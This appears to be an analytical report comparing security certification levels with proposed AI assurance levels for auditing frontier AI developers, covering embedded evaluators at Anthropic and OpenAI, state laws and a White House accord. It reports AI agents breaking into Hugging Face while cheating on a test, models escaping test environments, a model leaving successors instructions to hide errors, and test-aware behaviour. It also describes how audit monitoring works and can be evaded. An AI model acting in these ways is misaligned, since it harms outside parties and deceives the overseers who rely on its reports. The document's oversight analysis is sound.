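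Such a proof would be very useful for ordinary certified products. Janovsky and colleagues attribute 892 of the 3,114 flaws they found to buffer overflows. Buffer overflows and three related kinds of memory error together make up about half of the flaws, or somewhat less if some flaws belong to more than one kind. Certified products had much the same weaknesses as open-source software.

But memory errors are mistakes in the code, and the proofs for EAL7 do not cover the code. A developer would also have to prove the code correct, as the seL4 team did, and many of the affected products are far too large for that.

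A proof would not necessarily have caught the two Infineon flaws either. The faulty library produced two primes and a working key, so it could satisfy a specification that required nothing more. The proof would have failed only if the specification had also required the primes to be unpredictable. EUCLEAK depends on how long a calculation takes, which a specification of the correct result does not cover. Developers can also specify randomness and timing, but they have to anticipate that these properties matter.

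Proofs can also contain errors, at least if no program checks them. Anderson points out that researchers have broken many cryptographic algorithms and protocols that came with a security proof, usually because one of the assumptions was unrealistic or had become so.

A proof is therefore most valuable for a product with a narrow claim and few assumptions, such as a data diode. It is less valuable when users expect many kinds of protection, because the developer may leave one out of the specification.

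### How much security does another level buy?

Anderson uses a calculation to show why more testing does little to secure a large product. Suppose an operating system has a million flaws, and each takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one flaw a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so the defender has probably missed the attacker's flaw. Ten times as much testing would raise the chance of having found it to 10%.

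If the product had only ten such flaws, the same attacker would need about 100,000 years on average to find one. By this reasoning, making a product smaller improves its security far more than searching it more thoroughly for flaws. The simple structure that EAL6 and EAL7 require may matter more for security than the extra evidence. A developer can build a simple product without paying for a certificate, but buyers would then have to trust the developer's claim that it is simple.

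No one can currently say how much risk a given level removes. A certification body could measure part of this by planting known flaws in a product and counting how many the laboratory finds. If laboratories found 70 of 100 planted flaws at EAL4 and 75 at EAL7, buyers would know that the deeper search added little. The test would probably overstate the share of real flaws that laboratories find, because real flaws tend to be harder to find than planted ones.

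Without such figures, even a cautious buyer has little reason to pay much more for a higher level. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a buyer faces a 10% chance of a 10 million dollar loss over the life of a product. If EAL7 halved that chance, it would be worth 500,000 dollars. A buyer who thinks EAL7 is equally likely to halve the chance or make no difference should pay at most 250,000 dollars extra. In the choice model, going from EAL4 to EAL7 cost the firewall maker 4.5 million dollars. To cover that, the maker would need nine buyers if they were sure of the benefit, or eighteen if they were unsure.

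## How far up the AI assurance levels have developers gone?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of frontier AI developers. Developers have accepted audits at AAL-1. In October 2026, Anthropic announced an arrangement that looks close to AAL-2. No arrangement that Anthropic or OpenAI announced that autumn meets the conditions for AAL-3.

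The paper has 48 authors, who do not all endorse every claim in it. Six of them work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. These organisations have also done much of the auditing that developers have accepted so far, so they have a stake in the scale's content.

### What an AAL measures

Like an EAL, an AAL describes how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how good a company's safeguards are. An auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that the safeguards are very poor.

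The audits would cover more than security. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk: people misusing AI systems, for example for cyberattacks; systems behaving in ways nobody intended; theft of models or data, or tampering with them; and harm from people's relationship with AI, such as emotional dependence.

The biggest difference from the EAL scale is that a higher AAL widens the audit as well as deepening it. An AAL-1 audit covers one AI system, while an AAL-3 audit covers everything the company does unless there is a reason to leave something out. An AI developer therefore cannot take one small, simple product to the highest level, as Fox Crypto did with its data diode.

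Brundage and colleagues widened the scope because an auditor can be right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The audit covers the best-known product, but the company also runs a riskier version, such as an internal tool with broader permissions.
- The model stays the same, but after the audit the company connects it to a new tool or loosens a filter.
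- Each part is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when other software chains many of its actions together.
- The public service is secure, but the computers that store the model are not. A thief who copies the model can run it without any of the company's safeguards.

The wider scope makes the top level much harder to reach, as the list of required features did in the Orange Book.

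### The four levels

Access is cumulative in this table, so each level includes what the levels before it provide.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | At least several months | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to AI systems | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training logs; computing records | Full access to all models and training data | Logs across all infrastructure that reveal tampering |
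| Access to the company | Organisation chart, key staff, written statements | Records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | Any system, process, decision or relevant employee | Short-notice inspections by several teams |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice; selective reporting of test results | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
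| Cannot detect | Anything the company hides on purpose | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware; collusion between several parties | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| Estimated cost | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Achievable now | Early to mid-2026 | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

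Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates with "very high uncertainty". They give one figure for the top two levels together, so the table doesn't show how much more AAL-4 would cost than AAL-3. The dates for those levels assume that heavy investment starts soon. Automation could make audits cheaper over time, but auditors may spend the savings on more computing power for their tests.

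An AAL-1 audit would cost about as much as an EAL4 evaluation did in the laboratories' old figures, but it would support a more modest conclusion. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Only an AAL-3 auditor could report that the company had carried out no large training run in secret.

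The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might mean those that had a system within three months of the state of the art at some point in the past year. For now, it recommends only research and pilots for AAL-3 and for AAL-4, the highest level.

### What AAL-4 would involve

At AAL-3, auditors assume that their monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Someone who believes the company would exploit any chance to cheat would still not rely on such an audit when the stakes are very high. At AAL-4, auditors must reach a sound conclusion even if a well-resourced company is trying to deceive them.

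That requires evidence that the company cannot forge. One source is hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, using a secret key built into the chip. The auditors check the signature and compare the statement with what the company claims. This works only if nobody can copy the key or alter the chip, so the auditors would also take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering. A flaw like EUCLEAK, which was found in Infineon's chips, could still defeat attestation.

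Tamper-evident logs are another source. In a common design, each entry contains a mathematical fingerprint of the entry before it, so anyone who changes an old entry also has to change every later one. Suppose, for illustration, that a forbidden training run leaves traces in 60 log entries and the auditors check 5% of all entries at random. Their chance of seeing at least one trace is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. But if the company secretly deletes those entries first, the chance is zero however many the auditors check.

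The software that produces these records would be open source, and its developers would have to prove it correct, much as the seL4 team did for their kernel. Proof has a smaller role here than at EAL7 because it covers the auditors' tools and not the AI model.

AAL-4 would also require several audit teams, chosen independently and sharing no tools or suppliers, with full access to the company. They would inspect buildings and interview staff at short notice. Employees could earn a reward for reporting stolen models or undeclared computing power. Other specialists would attack the verification system to find out how a company might fool it.

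Governments would probably have to take part in an AAL-4 audit, because some of the information is secret and somebody has to enforce the findings. Auditors might need security clearances, and the teams might have to come from several countries. Brundage and colleagues took the idea of "very high assurance" from arms control, and one use they envision is checking an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety. They also think a single country might need AAL-4 if AI systems become much more dangerous. AAL-4 would be far more than an ordinary business purchase justifies.

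### Proving that nothing is missing

An auditor at the top two AI assurance levels has to show that it has seen every important model and training run, including any that the company did not mention, whereas a laboratory that evaluates a data diode has the whole product in front of it.

The main method is compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its computing hardware and checking that its declared projects account for all of that use. Suppose auditors examine a 30-day month at a developer with 100,000 AI chips, for a total of 3 million chip-days. If the records account for 97% of that total, 90,000 chip-days are unexplained, equivalent to 3,000 chips running all month. Whether this gap matters depends on what someone could build with that much computing power, which changes as training methods improve.

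Brundage and colleagues say compute accounting is technically hard, and at the lower levels auditors will probably have to take the company's figures on trust. A gap in the accounting could come from the company losing track of its own projects rather than from deception, though an auditor would want to know about that too.

### Keeping up with changes

An accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Developers adjust the model, change the surrounding software and add new tools, and users find new uses for the system. A Common Criteria certificate avoids this problem by covering only one version, but an AI audit with the same limit would be nearly useless to customers who always get the latest version.

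Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors would thoroughly review governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release, a training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated tools would monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as the public service's responses. Auditors would state the conditions each finding depends on, and the company's assurance level would drop automatically if any of those conditions no longer held.

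Nobody has agreed how large a change must be to affect a developer's assurance level. A low threshold could downgrade a developer every week over trivial updates, while a high one could leave its level in place as a model's behaviour gradually shifts. Financial auditors have rules of thumb for which errors are large enough to matter, but AI auditors have nothing equivalent yet.

### Openness against secrecy

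The evidence that would convince an outsider is often what the company most needs to protect. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are enough to run a copy of it. Training data and research records are valuable to competitors, and at least two frontier AI companies have had research stolen. Each auditor with full access is another person who could leak something or have their laptop hacked.

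The conflict is worst at AAL-4. Several teams, some perhaps from other countries, would need the deepest access, but export controls may forbid a company from showing certain information to foreigners. The auditors would then have to persuade people who can't see the evidence, including rival governments. An auditor who works for several developers could also reveal one company's secrets to another, even by accident.

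One partial solution comes from company mergers, where a small "clean team" reviews confidential files in an isolated workspace and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would be an unfair advantage. AI auditors could work similarly, on the company's premises and devices. The workspace should also prevent the company from watching the tests, so that it can't prepare for them next time.

Engineers are also developing tools that let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights, and without the developer seeing the tests. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using protected areas inside Nvidia chips, but as of January 2026 only on small systems that no customer used.

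### Who pays at each level

At both AAL-1 and AAL-2, a developer can pay its own auditor, provided the fee does not depend on the result. At AAL-1 the auditor must disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2 the auditor must not depend heavily on one client, must disclose the terms of the work, and must observe waiting periods when people move between the auditor and the developer.

Starting at AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues set no separate payment rule for AAL-4, so this one presumably applies there too. The rule addresses Anderson's complaint that developers can shop around for an undemanding laboratory. In the choice model, it removes the auditor's fee from C, but the developer still bears the staff time, the disruption and the risk of a leak.

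The limit on how much an auditor can depend on one client is hard to meet in such a small industry. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An auditor that charges one developer $1 million for an AAL-2 audit would need total annual fees of about $6.7 million under the 15% rule, or $10 million under the 10% rule. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, and that auditors could earn part of their income outside frontier AI. They wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

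In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised a question that was still open that autumn: "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?"

### Testing before release

The oldest kind of outside scrutiny is testing a model shortly before its public release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about their safety practices, that the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and three independent organisations (METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs) had tested its o3 model. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of the model as well as the candidates for release.

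Working with a government institute can lead to changes in the product. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the US and UK institutes with improvements to its systems, including work on safeguards against biological misuse. This is OpenAI's own account, but the company has little reason to exaggerate how much its systems needed improving.

Access to several versions is one of the conditions for AAL-1, so the o3 tests were probably at or near that level, but most outside testing was not. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators in December 2025 had only the access that any customer has, and they learned little about how the company makes decisions. Developers also often updated a system after testing without letting the evaluators test it again.

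Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even good tests of a finished model come too late, because a model can do serious damage inside the company long before its release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

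Apollo's main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. A test of the final version could not have prevented the incident, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it offers the alternative it recommends as a service, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

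### Reviews of risk reports and incidents

Developers have also let outsiders check their risk assessments. Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of its models sabotaging work inside the company, and METR reviewed it. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of them work at METR, but their claim is modest because AAL-1 is the lowest level.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has published a trial review of one Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the next report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Even an expert review like this can be narrow. SecureBio sees limited information and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

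METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face incident. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR then began to look into cases in which Anthropic's models had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Incident reviews are hard to place on the AAL scale. They can examine one event in great depth, with transcripts and staff interviews, but they start from a known failure, and an auditor at AAL-3 would have to find failures that nobody has noticed.

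OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. Competitors have the expertise and a motive to find flaws, as do the rival contractors who check NASA's software. But companies that expect to test each other again may be lenient, and neither is independent in the sense Brundage and colleagues require.

### Certificates for security and management

AI developers' SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates fall outside the AAL scale. They deal with information security, one of the four kinds of risk, and the auditor does not examine whether a model might deceive its developer or help someone build a weapon.

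ISO 42001, a newer standard for how an organisation manages AI, is more relevant. OpenAI names it in its governance framework as one of the standards that inform its approach. A company can follow a standard without anyone checking, so this statement alone is not evidence that OpenAI is certified. Even a certificate would mainly show that the company has a system for managing risks, but an AAL-2 auditor would have to check whether employees follow it.

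### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to giving this access without waiting for other companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the pledge, which compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

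OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that OpenAI would do likewise. If both companies had kept their promises as worded, their evaluators would have had much of what AAL-2 requires and some of what AAL-3 requires.

Negotiations over the details were difficult. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. METR responded with its own public conditions, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about what the company had withheld.

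### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work. According to Reuters, six METR employees have offices and computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (how they are designed).

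Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. METR has the highest tier and SecureBio the lowest. Evaluators in the middle tier see more than SecureBio does and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The tiers amount to a private assurance scale in which the developer decides which evaluator gets which tier.

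On these terms, METR's work should meet most of the conditions for AAL-2. The team can gather its own evidence, follow events as they happen, and look beyond a single model. The work falls well short of AAL-3, which requires full access to every model, several accredited auditors, and an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports. METR still has to show that the access works in practice, and a published risk assessment from the team will be better evidence of that than the announcement.

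Anthropic's other large evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, has financial ties to Anthropic that could compromise its independence. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluations, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, and Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting. The nonprofits in talks with Anthropic would use their own funding, according to Tom's Guide.

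Accenture and Anthropic each expect to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years, or at least $200 million a year on average. If an AAL-4 audit cost $5 million a year, it would take up at most 2.5% of Anthropic's average annual spending under that plan. The firewall maker in the choice model stops because of cost, but the audit fee is unlikely to be what keeps a leading AI developer from a higher AAL.

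### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a different task: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team is checking whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI had earlier found that, during training, its GPT-5.6 Sol model began leaving future versions instructions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

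The Apollo pilot is built around four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One is that training did not reward models for subverting controls, and another is that models have not tried to subvert controls during internal use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had recommended this design, in which evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer. The claims work much like a security target in Common Criteria. In both, a precise claim is easier to test, but the developer can satisfy it while a problem remains just outside its wording.

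METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model's successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess the monitoring systems meant to catch misbehaviour.

Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, and take no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. They can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refused. They may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings.

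Goodfire studies what happens inside models. Its researchers may see more of a model's internals than the other assessors do, but they mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, who use the results to improve training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Even with deep access, an assessor's work is an audit only if it gives outsiders a conclusion they can rely on.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
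|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under the pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Main subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion | OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Code, data, training results and model versions relevant to the claims | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
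| Main limits | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture | Set models and periods; only approved employees | OpenAI decides on every further request |
| Publication | Anthropic can redact but not veto | OpenAI can redact; claims based on staff conversations need its confirmation or independent evidence | OpenAI can redact; nothing on internal-only models |

### Is this what Altman promised?

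Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

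This matters for the assurance level because an AAL-2 auditor interviews staff to find out whether practice matches policy. An employee who knows that a manager has approved the conversation may be less frank. OpenAI had also fired three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious.

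OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. It plans a fuller assessment with Transluce in early 2027, so the company may eventually allow more than it did in the first pilots.

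Apollo itself seems to have become more critical, however. In November it called the pilot an ambitious first step. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) was reporting that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

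### Where each assessment falls

Only one placement in this table comes from Brundage and colleagues. The others are inferences from the published terms, and people who know the unpublished terms might disagree.

| Assessment | Approximate level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with ordinary customer access | Below AAL-1 | Inferred |
| Testing of OpenAI's o3 before release | At or near AAL-1 | Inferred |
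| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report | AAL-1 | Brundage and colleagues |
| SecureBio's review of one risk report chapter | AAL-1 at most, for one kind of risk | Inferred |
| SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | Outside the scale | Inferred |
| Transluce at OpenAI | AAL-1, with some deeper access | Inferred |
| Apollo and METR at OpenAI | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Inferred |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to AAL-2, if the terms hold | Inferred |

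Brundage and colleagues had expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, and even the most advanced of these arrangements came a few months after that. Progress has been faster on some parts of the scale than on others. Transluce takes no payment, so it already satisfies the AAL-3 rule against money from the audited company, but its access is mostly at AAL-1.

### Six people and one company

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to decline the audit. Anthropic could also end METR's access whenever it liked, whereas bank supervisors can rely on the law.

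Anthropic could end the arrangement, but it would have to do so publicly because it has already announced the arrangement and given up its veto. It would probably lose some trust, which gives METR a little leverage. The social ties are harder to fix, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them have worked together. Brundage and colleagues suggest using recent employees of AI companies only as specialist subcontractors, never as lead auditors.

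The size of the team may be a more serious limit. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. In audits of other large organisations, he has seen small teams find real problems only in the areas they had time to reach. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement "the best news I've seen all week".

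Suppose, roughly, that the company produces 500 relevant documents a week and such a team has six evaluators, who can each study ten randomly chosen documents properly in that time. Together they would cover 12% of the documents. If a problem shows up in one document every week, they have about a 72% chance of seeing it within ten weeks, but if it shows up in only one document overall, the chance is 12%. Good leads from employees would improve those odds considerably, which is one reason the rules on staff conversations matter.

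## What would bring developers to the highest AI audit?

METR works inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation, and OpenAI's assessors see what OpenAI agreed to show them. In the choice model, a developer seeks the highest level only if an important buyer or regulator refuses to accept less. Legislators, the White House and some insurers want outside checks on AI developers, but have so far asked for roughly AAL-2 at most. The clearest use for AAL-4 would be checking an agreement between rival states, if they reached one.

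### The first law that requires an audit

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies.

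The law counts a risk as catastrophic if an AI model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. An Illinois audit is therefore narrower than an AAL audit, which also covers smaller harms and emotional dependence on AI.

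The law does not mention AALs, so the right-hand column of this table is an inference.

| | What the Illinois law provides | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Once a year | AAL-1 or AAL-2 |
| Access | All materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents | AAL-2 |
| Tests of the AI models | Not required | Below AAL-1 |
| Comparison of policy with practice | Required | AAL-2 |
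| Independence | Neither party may have a financial interest in the other; the report lists conflicts of interest | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
| Payment | The developer may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result | AAL-1 or AAL-2 |
| Search for deliberate concealment | Not required | AAL-1 or AAL-2 |

The developer can make the auditor work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

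A quick review of a developer's documents might not satisfy the law, because the law requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", and Brundage and colleagues admit that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. The law may therefore push developers towards AAL-2, but it gives them no reason to go further. The required audits also test developers mainly against their own frameworks, so if a company has followed a weak framework, the auditor may have to report that it complied.

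The fines are small for companies of this size. They go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can impose them in court, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million, so a developer that cared only about the fine would gain little from one, and would lose money on AAL-3, which costs several million a year. Bad publicity is probably a stronger reason to comply.

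Illinois can let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal law requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent.

### California, New York and the EU

Illinois copied most of its law from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, but neither requires an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) suggests that other legislators may follow Illinois in moving from disclosure to outside verification, as the EU has done for online platforms.

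California took a different route with SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). An analysis of the bill for a California Assembly committee describes a new class of "independent verification organizations". These would be "effectively super-auditors" that could judge whether an AI system exceeds the legal minimum. Fathom, which employs one of Brundage's co-authors, sponsored the bill, and several technology trade associations opposed it.

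A scheme to get developers beyond the minimum needs to reward them. The first version of SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified AI model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). In the choice model, immunity would greatly increase L, the loss that a developer avoids by getting the certificate. But any qualifying certificate would bring immunity, so developers would look for the easiest one. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

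The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more kinds of risk than the state laws. Brundage and colleagues find that it fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers harm from people's relationship with AI, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act fully cover only information security. However, they compare which risks the rules address, not how deeply an outsider has to examine them.

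### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this.

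The external auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so weak controls that work as designed would pass.

The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but her question is fair when the companies both choose the auditors and write the standards.

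CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed with the administration to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards for the controls they are supposed to examine.

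The accord has had some effect. OpenAI said its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Altman had promised embedded evaluators 17 days before the signing, so OpenAI might have hired them anyway. The accord could matter more to signatories that had made no such promise.

According to the AI Responsibility Accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A new federal task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027, based on the 120-day deadline given in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If Congress turned the accord into law unchanged, the law would require every covered company to have an auditor but would not require a deep audit.

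### Governments as customers

Under a June 2026 executive order, the US government also asks developers for a month of access to their models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month is long enough for testing at AAL-1 but not at AAL-2, which takes at least several months.

Government purchasing could create stronger demand. Brundage and colleagues want agencies to require audits at a stated assurance level before they buy AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. They see this as a middle way between doing nothing and requiring audits of the whole industry.

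The history of security certification gives reason to doubt that government agencies would enforce an audit requirement. US agencies often waived their own requirements under the Orange Book, and the defence department suspended outside assessments of its contractors in 2026. An agency that insisted on AAL-3 today would have no frontier AI developer to buy from. It could wait, use a less capable system, or lower its requirement, and it would probably lower the requirement if it believed it needed the best AI available.

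A purchasing rule also affects only companies that want to sell to the government. Safe Superintelligence Inc., for example, doesn't focus on selling to businesses or even on releasing its systems, according to Brundage and colleagues. Such a company could still create serious risks through the models it uses internally.

### Business customers and insurers

A business that builds products on an AI model has good reasons to want the developer audited. It can't examine the model's training on its own, and if something goes wrong, an independent report may help it show in court that it took reasonable care. One audit can also serve thousands of customers, which is cheaper than each customer sending the developer its own questions.

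These are reasons to want some audit, though not necessarily a deep one. SOC 2 reports are popular because purchasing departments use them to screen vendors, and an AAL-1 or AAL-2 report could serve the same purpose. Few customers would pay extra to know that a developer has no secret training runs, since a secret run mostly endangers people other than the customer.

Insurers have more reason to care about the details. Some have begun to exclude AI harms from their policies, while others now sell special cover for them. An audit could give insurers the data they need to price this cover. They could also offer better terms to businesses that use audited models, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up, has already proposed a standard for this. Two of Brundage's co-authors work there, so the paper may be somewhat optimistic about insurance.

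An insurer might still offer little extra discount for the highest levels of assurance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer pays $40 million a year for cover, and its insurer offers a 10% discount for AAL-2 and 12% for AAL-4. If an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million and an AAL-4 audit costs $5 million, AAL-2 leaves the developer $3 million better off and AAL-4 leaves it $0.2 million worse off. A more general reason to expect small extra discounts at the highest levels is that insurers cap what they pay out. An insurer that has limited its cover to $500 million has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion. Brundage and colleagues themselves expect insurance to work best for the everyday risks of using AI, and less well for the uncertain risks of developing it.

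Lawsuits could also push developers toward deeper audits. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If courts start to award large damages for such incidents, L will rise, and developers may want an audit that finds problems before a prosecutor does. But they may also prefer a shallow audit, to avoid creating a detailed record of their own failures.

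### A rival government

A government that signs an agreement on AI with a rival must consider that the other side may cheat. If the United States and China agreed not to train certain kinds of AI, for example, neither could rely on an audit that assumes the company is honest or would trust an auditor the other had chosen. AAL-4 was designed for this situation, which resembles that of the defence ministry in the choice model that buys only at EAL7. The developer would take part because its own government had promised that it would.

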